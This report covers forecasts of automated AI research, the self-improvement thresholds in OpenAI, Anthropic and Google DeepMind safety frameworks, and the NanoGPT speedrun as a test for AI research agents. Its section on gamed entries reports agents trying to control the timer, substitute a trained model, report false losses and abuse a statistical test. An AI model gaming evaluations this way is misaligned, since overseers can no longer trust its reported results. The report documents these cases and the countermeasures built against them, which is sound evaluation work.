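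The milestone Cotra previously used, full automation of AI R&D, comes somewhat after parity. It is reached when the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. In January 2026 she gave this a 10% chance by the end of the year. A month later, in another post on Planned Obsolescence, she kept the 10% but conceded that her forecasts for software engineering were much too low. She had expected the longest 50% time horizon to reach about 24 hours by December, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. Her new guess was over 100 hours.

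She also argued that growth might speed up because most year-long projects consist of many shorter tasks, whereas a one-hour debugging task is hard to divide. Once agents can reliably complete tasks of about 80 hours, some could act as managers and divide larger projects among the rest. She doubted that this would work completely, and still considered AI systems weaker than human researchers in judgement and creativity.

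### Greenblatt's AI R&D parity

Greenblatt adopted Cotra's parity milestone and made the comparison more specific. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a leading company reaches AI R&D parity when it would be better off firing everyone who works on AI R&D than going back to the AI of 2020. "Everyone" includes anybody who can program or has done machine-learning research. Using 2020 as the baseline avoids having to imagine an AI company working with no AI at all, which it could hardly do.

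In the spring of 2026, Greenblatt put the chance of parity by the end of 2028 at 30%, with a median of early 2031. He reported that Cotra's median for the same milestone was early 2030. He gave full automation about a 26% chance by the end of 2028, but his definition is stricter than hers because it requires that firing everyone can slow progress by at most about 5%. Any company that meets this condition has almost certainly reached parity too. His figures therefore imply that if parity arrives by the end of 2028, the chance that full automation does as well is about 87% (26/30).

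A few months earlier, he had put the probability of full automation by that date at about 15%. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he had also put the probability that "powerful AI", which he took to include automated AI R&D, would arrive by early 2027 at about 6%. His argument relied largely on a trend in which the 50% time horizon would reach 16 hours at the end of 2026.

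New models then exceeded Greenblatt's expectations, and he saw AI systems complete software projects that would take a person months or years. The agents could easily check their results on these projects. An agent can write tests, run them, fix whatever fails and repeat until they pass, so it can usually recover from a bad decision. Much of AI R&D lacks this advantage because it depends on expensive experiments or on judgement about what to try. On a difficult AI R&D task that Greenblatt set, the agents achieved what a strong professional would do in a few days to a little over a week. They mostly made small adjustments, and they were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue.

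Greenblatt also warns against subtracting one median date from another. His median for AI that outperforms top experts at remote work is about 3.5 years later than his median for parity. But if parity arrives before 2035, he expects the gap to be only about 1.75 years. The figures differ because each step has some chance of taking a very long time. If two independent steps each take 1, 2 or 12 years with equal probability, the median for either step is 2 years, but the median for both together is 13. Subtracting the medians would give 11 years for the second step.

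### One laboratory under all three schemes

A hypothetical laboratory has 400 research engineers, and its rate of progress with both AI and people is set to 100 in each year. In the first year, progress would fall to 50 without AI and to 20 without people. In the second year, when AI is much more important, it would fall to 10 without AI and to 60 without people. The table assumes that the laboratory cares only about its rate of progress, and it uses Lifland and Jurkovic's version of the superhuman coder.

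| Milestone | Requirement | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | More progress without software engineers than without AI for coding | Passed: 75 against 60 | Passed: 95 against 20 |
| Superhuman coder | 12,000 agents, each 30 times as fast as the best engineer, on 5% of computing | Not passed: 4,000 agents, 10 times as fast | Not passed: 12,000 agents, 20 times as fast |
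| Adequacy | Some progress without people | Passed: 20 | Passed: 60 |
| Parity | More progress without people than without AI | Not passed: 20 against 50 | Passed: 60 against 10 |
| Superhuman AI researcher, new wording | More progress without people than the world's best researchers would make without AI | Not passed: 20 against 70 | Passed: 60 against 25 |
| Full automation, Cotra | Progress above 75 without people | Not passed: 20 | Not passed: 60 |
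| Full automation, Greenblatt | Progress of about 95 or more without people | Not passed: 20 | Not passed: 60 |
| Supremacy | Progress above 100 without people | Not passed: 20 | Not passed: 60 |

In the second year, the laboratory has a superhuman AI researcher under the new wording but still lacks a superhuman coder under the old one. Two forecasters using different wordings could therefore seem to disagree about the laboratory when both are right.

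The laboratory's multiplier is 100/50, or 2, in the first year and 100/10, or 10, in the second. A generation that used to take six months takes 91 days in the first year and 18 in the second. A laboratory can reach parity with only a small speedup. If progress fell to 70 without AI and to just over 70 without people, the laboratory would have reached parity with a multiplier of only 1.4, and a generation would still take more than four months.

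### How the dates have moved

When AI 2027 came out, Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman coder was 2030 and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic's was 2028, although both considered 2027 one of the most likely years. At the end of 2025, the project's new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had, largely because it used a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before full automation. Kokotajlo's own estimate became "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*.

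The forecast dates then moved earlier again. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August the AI Futures Project reported slightly shorter timelines. Kokotajlo then gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues announced that they all now thought a superhuman AI researcher was likely to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that Lifland's median had been about 2030. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

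The main reason was a METR study of Anthropic, published five days earlier. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the AI contribution alone would make progress 1.7 times as fast, a level that the AI 2027 scenario does not reach until five months later. This estimate contradicted the assumption behind their longer timelines, that AI would bring only modest speed-ups before it could do the whole job. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speed-up in 2026, of 1.15 to 1.3 times. His parity forecast and Cotra's median of early 2030 both predate the study.

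A multiplier of 1.7 would shorten a six-month generation to about 107 days. One generation a day would require a multiplier about a hundred times as large, so the new dates depend on gains in speed continuing to produce further gains. METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent this within a year, but it was not confident in that finding. It also said the true overall acceleration could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

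Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who says the report "is missing too much". Cotra also called in the magazine for far more and better concrete evidence, even though some of what exists "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

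In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam disputes the link between benchmarks and real work, arguing that benchmark tasks have clear right answers while work inside a company is messier. Between June and October 2026, the length of real internal tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than AI 2027 or an extrapolation of METR's time horizons would predict. METR's estimate for Anthropic also concerns well-specified tasks, so both findings could be correct. In that case, AI would be improving quickly at the parts of research that are easy to score, and when a superhuman AI researcher arrived would depend on how soon AI became as good at the other parts.

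## Speed thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks

Some AI companies set thresholds for faster AI research in their safety frameworks. A safety framework is a public document in which a developer lists the abilities that would make its models dangerous and commits to precautions once a model has them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all list the ability to accelerate AI research, and some of their thresholds depend on how quickly capabilities advance. Unlike a forecaster's milestone, these thresholds may require a company that crosses them to tighten its security or stop work.

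### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. Each has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in self-improvement when its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. This threshold measures help with labour and doesn't specify a rate of progress. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have an "automated research intern" and to use 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. However, an intern that does well-defined tasks under direction may still fall short of a mid-career engineer.

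OpenAI's Critical threshold is fully automated AI R&D, and meeting either of two indicators is enough to reach it. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is a generational improvement "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", sustained for several months. OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3, two models trained to reason at length before answering, as an example of a generational improvement. It gives four weeks as an example of the shortened time, which implies that equivalent progress took about 20 weeks in 2024.

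OpenAI treats High as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate. High requires stronger security controls, and OpenAI wants its investments in safety research, operations and security to be well advanced by then, because Critical could follow. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. It reasons that research at such a pace could produce new capabilities and risks faster than its staff could identify them, and that people could lose control of the system.

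The version of 15 April 2025 still appears to be in force. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats that version's definition of the Critical level for cybersecurity, which Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach. In response, OpenAI paused work that did not meet its new safeguards, resumed it once it complied, and released the model. A Critical finding in self-improvement might likewise interrupt development only briefly.

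### Anthropic's twofold acceleration

Anthropic's threshold is a smaller speed-up. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets the threshold at AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity. On 2 April, Anthropic (2026) clarified in version 3.1 that it meant progress in aggregate AI capabilities, which is harder to double than researchers' productivity.

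Under Anthropic's October 2024 policy, a model crossed the AI R&D threshold if it could either fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company or cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", meaning faster growth in effective compute. In March 2025 Anthropic split these tests into separate levels, AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5, and gave more detail on the safeguards for each.

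Anthropic's AI R&D-5 threshold corresponded to a roughly thousandfold increase in effective compute in one year. This equals two years of growth at the earlier rate, since Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of the world's most capable model had grown about 35-fold a year between early 2018 and early 2024 (35² is roughly 1,000). The company could act on a projected increase as well as an observed one, so it did not have to wait for the year to end.

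The survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute used the same baseline for its threefold acceleration over two years. If effective compute grows three times as fast as the baseline over two years, it must grow at least that fast in one of them, so Anthropic's twofold pace is at least as likely as the survey's threefold one. The median expert gave the threefold acceleration a 20% chance of happening before 2029, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. This comparison applies only to the pace, because the survey counted acceleration from any cause, while Anthropic requires AI to be the cause.

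### Google DeepMind's acceleration and automation levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets thresholds, called critical capability levels, at which a model may pose severe risks without further precautions. Version 3.0, from September 2025, has two for machine-learning research. The acceleration level applies when developers have used AI to make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. The automation level applies when a model can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable total cost.

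The wording doesn't quantify "substantially" or specify the dates that "historical" covers. The automation level has no speed requirement, so a model that took as long as the human team would qualify if it cost about the same.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, published on 17 April 2026, added tracked capability levels, which prompt an assessment and some precautions before a model reaches a critical level. The only tracked level in its chapter on machine-learning research and misalignment concerns stealth and situational awareness, a model's ability to evade oversight and understand its own circumstances. The framework sets no such early threshold for the speed of research.

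### A 20-week generation under each threshold

Suppose a company took 20 weeks to produce a generation of models in 2024. The table shows how long the same improvement would take at each threshold.

| Threshold | What it measures | Baseline | Period | Time for the same generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help given to every researcher | Researchers' work in 2024 | None stated | No set time |
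| OpenAI, Critical (lagging indicator) | Wall-clock time for a generation | Equivalent progress in 2024 | Several months | 4 weeks |
| Anthropic | Progress in aggregate AI capabilities | Average pace, 2018–2024 | One year | 10 weeks, if 2024 was an average year |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Pace of AI progress | Historical rate | None stated | Under 20 weeks, with no set time |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Ability to do a team's work | A human team and its cost | None stated | No set time |
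| One-day test, for a full generation | Wall-clock time for a successor | The preceding model | 24 hours | 1 day |

A model could reach OpenAI's High level yet do little to shorten the 20 weeks a generation takes. If people work for six of those weeks and wait for the other 14, an assistant that halves their working time would only cut the total to 17 weeks.

At the Critical pace, a new generation would appear every four weeks, but the lagging indicator also requires that pace to last "several months". If that means three months, the company will have made progress that would have taken 65 weeks at the 2024 pace before the indicator applies. If it means six months, that progress would have taken 130 weeks, or two and a half years. The leading indicator is meant to give an earlier warning, but it can do so only if the company recognizes a superhuman researcher when it has one.

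The ten-week figure for Anthropic depends on how fast progress was in 2024 compared with the 2018–2024 average. If progress in 2024 was 1.5 times as fast as the average, doubling the average would mean only 1.33 times the 2024 pace, and a generation would take 15 weeks. The doubled pace would have to last for a year, long enough for the company to produce three or four such generations.

Fitting 20 weeks of progress into a day requires a 140-fold speed-up, far above the thresholds of fivefold for OpenAI and twofold for Anthropic. If growth in computing supplies half of normal progress and continues at its usual rate, software progress would have to be three times as fast as normal to reach Anthropic's threshold, nine times as fast to reach OpenAI's, and about 280 times as fast to fit 20 weeks of progress into a day. AI 2027 estimates that software progress would be 5 times as fast with a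 superhuman coder and 25 times as fast with a superhuman AI researcher. By these estimates, a company would reach Anthropic's threshold before it had a superhuman coder, and OpenAI's before it had a superhuman AI researcher.

The answer changes if a smaller improvement counts as better. At OpenAI's fivefold pace, one day produces as much progress as five days did in 2024, or one twenty-eighth of a generation, and a sensitive enough benchmark might detect that gain. A company could also release a slightly better post-trained model every day without coming near any of these thresholds.

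### What the companies have concluded about their models

OpenAI's evidence on self-improvement for GPT-6 Astra comes from tests of separate skills. In the most realistic test, the model looks for 41 bugs that occurred in OpenAI's own research experiments and took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI chose debugging because bugs waste computing and delay results, and finding them requires searching through a lot of information but no new infrastructure. It therefore expects debugging skill to be an early sign of research ability.

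Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41. OpenAI reports that this is better than Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but below the score that would indicate High capability. Other tests cover writing fast code for OpenAI's own hardware, training a small language model in less time, post-training small open models within five hours, and machine-learning competitions. A company can run all of these tests before a release, but none measures how long it takes to develop a whole generation of AI systems, so a model could do well on every test even if full-scale training took as long as before.

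An indicative score is not conclusive under OpenAI's rules, because the company also weighs other evidence. Some of that evidence may be in its own research records. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) cited "rapid progress in our internal research" as one reason for strengthening safeguards.

Anthropic has found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models have reached its threshold. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, the level for automating entry-level research, but acknowledged that making this determination confidently now required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It had already promised sabotage risk reports for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that its precautions would not depend solely on judging whether a model had reached the threshold.

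In the summer of 2026, Anthropic applied the newer threshold to Claude Opus 5 and again concluded that the model did not cross it. Anthropic said that Opus 5 was not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers, and that AI had not caused a dramatic enough acceleration. It had earlier published examples of Claude Opus 4.8 falling short of human researchers, including cases of fabrication and ignored corrections. Such examples are good evidence that a model cannot fully substitute for researchers, but weaker evidence about speed, because an unreliable model can still save a lot of time if people catch its mistakes.

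The finding on Opus 5 may not apply to Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September. After METR's November study of the company, it is also less clear than it was in the summer whether the threshold has been reached. Based on that study, the AI Futures Project estimated a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, just below the threshold of two, with a wide margin of error. However, METR measured well-specified tasks at a single company, while Anthropic's threshold concerns AI capabilities in general and uses an older baseline.

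The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers machine-learning research as one of four risk domains, and Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached a critical level in that domain. The company does not appear to have published a finding for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced at the end of September 2026.

### Old baselines and missing comparisons

The baseline is uncertain in OpenAI's example of a 2024 generation, the step from o1 to o3. The company released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, announced o3 on 20 December and released o3 on 16 April 2025. The step took 99 days if counted to the announcement and 216 if counted to the release, so one fifth of it is about 20 or 43 days. The framework's figure of four weeks falls between the two, but OpenAI does not specify when to start or stop counting.

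*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes a broader version of this criticism. It objects that OpenAI defines neither a "generational improvement" nor "several months", and offers no way to compare the size of improvements across releases. Comparing improvements gets harder as the baseline ages. If o3 gained 30 points over o1 on some test, no later model can gain 30 points over one that already scores 95%, so OpenAI has to choose another test and decide what gain on it is equivalent. Researchers also already had AI tools by 2024, so the baseline for the High threshold includes AI assistance.

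A fixed baseline has the advantage of counting acceleration that builds up over several years. If OpenAI compared each year with the one before, progress could double in speed every year without ever reaching the fivefold threshold. Measured against 2024, the speedup would pass fivefold in the third year.

A baseline from the past also cannot show how much AI contributed. Suppose a generation that took 20 weeks now takes ten, a twofold speed-up. If the company has bought enough extra chips that it would have needed only 12 weeks without AI, AI has made it 1.2 times faster. But if the easy ideas have run out and the same improvement would now take 40 weeks without AI, AI has made it four times faster.

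To determine how much of a speedup AI caused, a company would need a similar group of researchers working without AI, with the same chips and starting model, for long enough to produce a new model generation. No developer is likely to pay for that. Short randomized trials are cheaper, but they measure individual tasks, so a company would still have to estimate how the time saved affects the whole cycle. Anthropic's threshold depends heavily on such estimates because it concerns acceleration caused by AI. OpenAI's lagging indicator also refers to a model "causing" the improvement. However, a company worried about losing oversight has reason to act on the speedup whatever its cause.

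### Companies as their own judges

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews the test results and recommends whether to treat a threshold as crossed. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without consulting the group. A board committee can review leadership's decisions, and the full board can reverse them. OpenAI says it will use outside evaluators when it considers deeper testing necessary and suitable evaluators are available.

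The people who make the decision therefore also bear its consequences, and at the Critical level they must halt development while competitors continue. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if it can confirm that another developer has released a Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and publicly announce the change, and it must remain more protective than the other developer.

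Companies have a practical reason to judge themselves, since only they have full records of when a project began, how much computing it used and what the AI did. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists evidence Anthropic shared for a review of its February 2026 risk report, including an internal review and some results from its monitoring for signs of faster AI R&D. Since 29 April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose outside trustees have a role in appointing directors, can request external reviews of these reports and approves the reviewers. Anthropic still makes the initial determination. Google DeepMind also makes its own determination and involves outside parties where it considers this necessary or appropriate.

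*OpenAI's red line* proposes a threshold that would not depend on a company's account of its own progress. Development would halt when a model's 50% time horizon, as METR measures it, passed two months, and an independent body would do the evaluation. This threshold would probably trigger earlier than a fivefold speed-up that has lasted for months, and outsiders could test a model without seeing the company's research records. But the evaluation would require enough tasks that take a skilled person around two months, which are expensive to create and hard to score. It would also measure the difficulty of the work a model can do, while OpenAI's concern is how quickly new models appear.

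## The NanoGPT speedrun: training a small language model in less time

The thresholds in company frameworks concern whole generations of frontier models, which outsiders cannot time. The NanoGPT speedrun is a much smaller case that anyone can check. It is a public competition, started in 2024 by the machine-learning researcher Keller Jordan, to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. A run now takes less than two minutes, so people can try to build a better system within a day, although "better" here means only that training reaches the same quality sooner.

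### The rules and the loss

Ecosyste.ms' *RWKV-7* has a copy of the competition's instructions from November 2024, when there were three rules. Entrants could not change how data reached the model, except for the amount used at each step. The model could use at most 124 million parameters for each token. It had to reach a validation loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a large collection of text from the web. Entrants could change anything else. The hardware is a single machine with eight H100 chips.

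Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text that was not in its training data. At each point in the text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. If the token that comes next had probability *p*, the loss there is −ln *p*, and the validation loss is the average over the whole text. At a loss of 3.28, the model typically gives the right token a probability of e^−3.28, about 3.8%, as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely tokens. A model that gave equal probability to each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8.

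Jordan chose 3.28 to match Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest version of GPT-2, according to a later copy of the instructions on Ecosyste.ms. The official time covers only the training run, not the work that led to it.

### From 45 minutes to 77 seconds

| Date | Training time | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 | 45 minutes | Starting point, Karpathy's training code |
| 6 June 2024 | 31.4 minutes | More modern network design, better learning rate |
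| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | The Muon optimizer |
| 18 October 2024 | 12.0 minutes | Several changes, the last a newer version of PyTorch |
| 10 November 2024 | 7.23 minutes | Several changes, the last including a doubled learning rate |
| January 2025 | About 3 minutes | Many changes |
| About October 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | Many changes |
| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | Many changes |
| June 2026 | 77.34 seconds | Changes by an AI system |

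*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record barely moved in the first half of 2025. The record then began to fall again. According to a post by Wang (2026), an AI system built by the company Recursive set the June 2026 time, beating the previous record of 79.7 seconds. By then, training was about 35 times as fast as when the speedrun began.

The best-known improvement is Muon, an optimizer, which is a rule for turning a model's errors into changes to its parameters. Most parameters are in matrices, and at each training step the optimizer computes an update matrix *G* for each one. A few directions usually dominate *G*, so the model learns slowly in all the others. *G* can be factored into *USVᵀ*, where *S* contains the strength of each direction. Muon replaces *G* with an approximation of *UVᵀ*, which gives every direction roughly the same strength.

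Doing this exactly would take too long, so Muon instead scales *G* down to a matrix *X* and applies the formula *X* → 3.4445*X* − 4.7750(*XXᵀ*)*X* + 2.0315(*XXᵀ*)²*X* five times. The strengths end up between roughly 0.68 and 1.13 instead of all being 1, but Jordan found that this hardly matters. With Muon, the model needed about a third less text to reach the same loss, and each step took less than 2% longer.

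Other records needed much less thought. Installing a newer version of PyTorch, the software library that runs the training, cut the time from 13.1 minutes to 12.0. That record and the one before it, which spread Muon's calculations across the eight chips, are both dated 18 October 2024. So at this scale, people were already producing a better system within a day of the previous one, about a year before an AI agent was first credited on a record.

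Most records take longer than a day to find. METR (2026) interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. The contributors estimated that each took between 5 and 40 hours of work, most of it on ideas that failed. Only the quickest clearly fits into a single day. It was a one-line change from an existing paper, followed by some tuning, and it made training 1.3% faster. Paired Head Attention, a new way for the model to relate words to one another, made training 3.1% faster and took about three days over a Christmas break. The contributor tried about 30 ideas in that time.

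Between January 2025 and April 2026, the community set 64 records, or about one a week. None of them cut the time by more than 8%.

### METR's analysis of 77 records

In April 2026, a METR researcher went through the 77 records set by that March and, with help from Anthropic's Claude Code, classified the idea behind each. METR used two scales. The first is depth, or how non-obvious the idea was:

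- *Shallow* ideas include upgrading a library or adjusting a setting.
- *Moderate* ideas adapt something known in a way that takes expertise.
- *Deep* ideas are novel, or carry a method over from an unexpected field.
- *Breakthroughs* are new research that others have widely adopted. Muon is METR's example.

The second scale is the idea's origin. An entrant could import a technique unchanged, adapt it substantially or invent it.

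Training became 31 times as fast overall, and shallow and moderate ideas together made it about 21 times as fast. Because speedups multiply, deep ideas and breakthroughs together contributed the remaining factor of about 1.5. By origin, imported ideas made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas 3.0 times and invented ideas 1.6 times.

These totals mostly reflect the early months, when entrants were catching up with published research. One record came from switching to FlexAttention, a newly released tool for programming the part of the model that relates words to one another. The switch made training 30% faster. The tool was sophisticated but fairly simple to adopt. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records. After January 2025, a third of the records were inventions, and the gains were smaller.

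Four of the 77 records, all from late 2025 and early 2026, are credited to an AI agent and a person. The agents were Hiverge, Locus, Aster and Station, each a special-purpose research system from a different company. The first three mainly made calculations or memory use more efficient. Station adjusted the training schedule and also found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings without any warning, a bug that people had missed for months.

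METR rated all four contributions as shallow or moderate and none as inventions, though the ratings rest on one researcher's judgement. METR doesn't conclude that agents have shallower ideas than people, because four human records picked at random from the same period could easily look similar. Nobody outside the four companies knows how many attempts failed, how much computing power the agents used or how closely people directed them.

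### Agents on the same task

In 2025, researchers at Meta turned the record history into a benchmark of 19 tasks. In each task, an agent received the code for one record and had to reproduce the speedup of the next, with anything from no hints to a detailed description of the change. The agents struggled even with detailed hints. This result is more than a year old and covers only known improvements. Later experiments asked agents to find improvements themselves.

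Karpathy's autoresearch, the tool behind his 700-experiment run, reverses the speedrun's rule by fixing the training time and comparing the loss. According to the announcement, reproduced by Garry's List, every training run lasts exactly five minutes on one chip. That allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. A person writes the agent's instructions, and the agent edits the training code and keeps the changes that lower the validation loss. The fixed time makes very different designs comparable, since a larger model helps only if it lowers the loss despite its slower steps. But the results depend on the chip, so people with different hardware can't compare theirs.

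OpenAI's version is closer to the original, but uses one H100 instead of eight. The agent has to reach a target loss in as little training time as possible, and its score is the fraction by which it shortens the baseline time. OpenAI reports a score of 72.38% for the best human solution, which means it trains about 3.6 times as fast as the baseline. Speedrunners have cut their original time by 97%, so OpenAI presumably started from much faster code or compared its models with a different human solution.

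On this test, GPT-5.6 Sol did substantially better than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better still. Prime Intellect, which provides computing for AI training, says the test lasts less than a day. If so, it is very nearly the one-day test for a small model, though the agent only has to beat the baseline it was given.

Beating the latest record is harder. In July, METR reported on six models that it had started from a record of 85.56 seconds, set in March. Each agent had 32 chips and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, which METR equates to one or two human contributions. (METR used the same runs to compare the cost of agents and people, as "Research-engineering tests with a time limit" explains.)

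The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the agents' changes. He liked GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds text to the chips, which was based on the model's study of how long each step took. He would have accepted about 70% of the ideas from these two models, but described the ideas as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 had tried around 650 variants, most of them different combinations of the same few settings.

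### Prime Intellect's 153 runs

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) reports the largest public experiment of this kind, with 153 runs across 18 models. Some runs lasted more than a week, and each agent had a machine with eight H200 chips. The agents worked on a variant of the speedrun that counts training steps, or updates to the model's parameters, instead of seconds. A method that needs fewer but slower steps can therefore win this variant even if it would lose the original competition.

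The agents started from a well-tuned recipe that needed 3,290 steps. The human record was 2,600 steps, though the competition had not yet confirmed it. The agents had no internet access, and Prime Intellect told them only that a better method existed. The table shows the best run for six of the models and the share of the 690-step gap it closed.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Gap closed after 24 hours | Final steps | Gap closed in the end | Length of run |
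|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 41% | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 36% | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 24% | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 16% | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 19% | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 days |

Nearly every model built a better system than the starting recipe within a day, but none matched the human record, even with a week or more. The agents' starting point also affects how impressive the percentages look. Prime Intellect cites another test, NanoGPT-Bench by the company Intology, in which agents had 2.7 days to repeat five months of human progress on the speedrun and recovered less than 10% of it.

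Small differences in the table mean little. Two runs of the same model with the same scaffold typically finished 54 steps apart after 24 hours, while only ten steps separate Opus 5 from Kimi K3 in the final results. Prime Intellect usually launched at least three runs for each model and continued only the most promising one after about a day. The figures therefore come from good attempts, and an average attempt would have done worse. The 194-step difference between Fable 5 and Opus 5 is harder to attribute to luck, although Fable 5 also had three times as much time.

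Most of the gains came from changes to the optimizer, such as limits on the size of each update and a learning rate that stays high for longer. Nearly all the models found the same ideas, but they differed in how carefully they ran experiments. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run, and Grok 4.5 twice gave up on a useful technique because of bugs in its own code. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and retested failed ideas after the training recipe had changed; one late retest saved 31 steps. When single changes stopped helping, Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that each made results worse alone but helped together.

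None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect had seen the same weakness in May, when agents with access to other people's entries reached 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990. Those agents were good at combining and tuning methods but needed new human records to keep improving. Three months later, the human record had fallen to 2,600 steps. In the August experiment, the company cut off internet access partly because it suspected that the agents had been relying too much on existing entries. It still can't tell whether the lack of new ideas is a limit of the models or a result of the speedrun setting.

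The speedrun suits AI in that it gives results quickly, but one of the contributors METR interviewed said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." If so, agents that can test hundreds of variants but rarely have a new idea will add less than their speed suggests.

### Lucky seeds and gamed entries

Two runs of the same code end with different losses. Each run starts from a seed, a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the parameters' starting values. An entrant whose code just misses the target could try one seed after another until a run's loss fell below 3.28.

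A competition can prevent this with rules like Prime Intellect's. To claim a record, an agent had to train the model eight times on seeds it could not change, and the average loss had to be below 3.27859. The company says a recipe would pass by luck alone only about once in a thousand attempts, which implies that the loss typically varies by about 0.0013 between runs. Suppose a recipe's true average loss is 3.281, slightly above the target of 3.28. A single run would get below the target about 22% of the time, and an entrant who tried five seeds would have a better than 70% chance of at least one apparent success. The average of eight runs would almost never fall below 3.27859.

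The competition had accepted the starting recipe at 3,250 steps, but the recipe needed 3,290 to pass Prime Intellect's stricter test. Jordan's early instructions had already suggested aiming for a loss of 3.278 to leave a margin, and cited a rerun of one entry as a warning.

Agents can also mistake noise for progress. An agent that scores hundreds of variants and keeps the best will tend to pick one that was merely lucky. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress in METR's experiment, but the gains disappeared when METR ran the models' final programs again. In Prime Intellect's experiment, the instructions slightly overstated the noise. The agent measured the noise itself in about 60 of 100 runs, and those runs were concentrated near the top of the results.

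Timing varies too, because machines differ in speed, so the speedrun credits only the difference between old and new code on the same machine. When one entrant reran the code behind a record of 86.10 seconds, it took 86.74 seconds, and the improved code took 86.22. The new code would have looked slower if compared directly with the official record, so the maintainer subtracted the 0.52-second gain from 86.10 and recorded 85.58.

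Preventing deliberate shortcuts requires different safeguards. In early versions of METR's test, agents tried to control the timer, use an already trained model and report a false loss. METR moved the timer and the loss calculation into files that the agents couldn't edit, and added a check that the model was untrained when the clock started. Prime Intellect also saw models abuse its statistical test in earlier experiments. In the August runs, it had another AI model check for cheating every hour, and stopped these checks after hundreds of reports found none.

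Some tricks obey the rules but help only with this one target. One agent in METR's experiment stopped training part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target of 3.28. The maintainer rejected that change as brittle, though he thought the underlying technique was reasonable.

Models may also remember earlier solutions, since the whole record history is public. METR first started agents from a five-minute record set in November 2024. Claude Opus 4.7 said it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and then used ideas from later records. METR did not count those runs as evidence and started again from the March 2026 record, after checking that none of the models could name anything that came later.

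### Whether the gains carry over to large models

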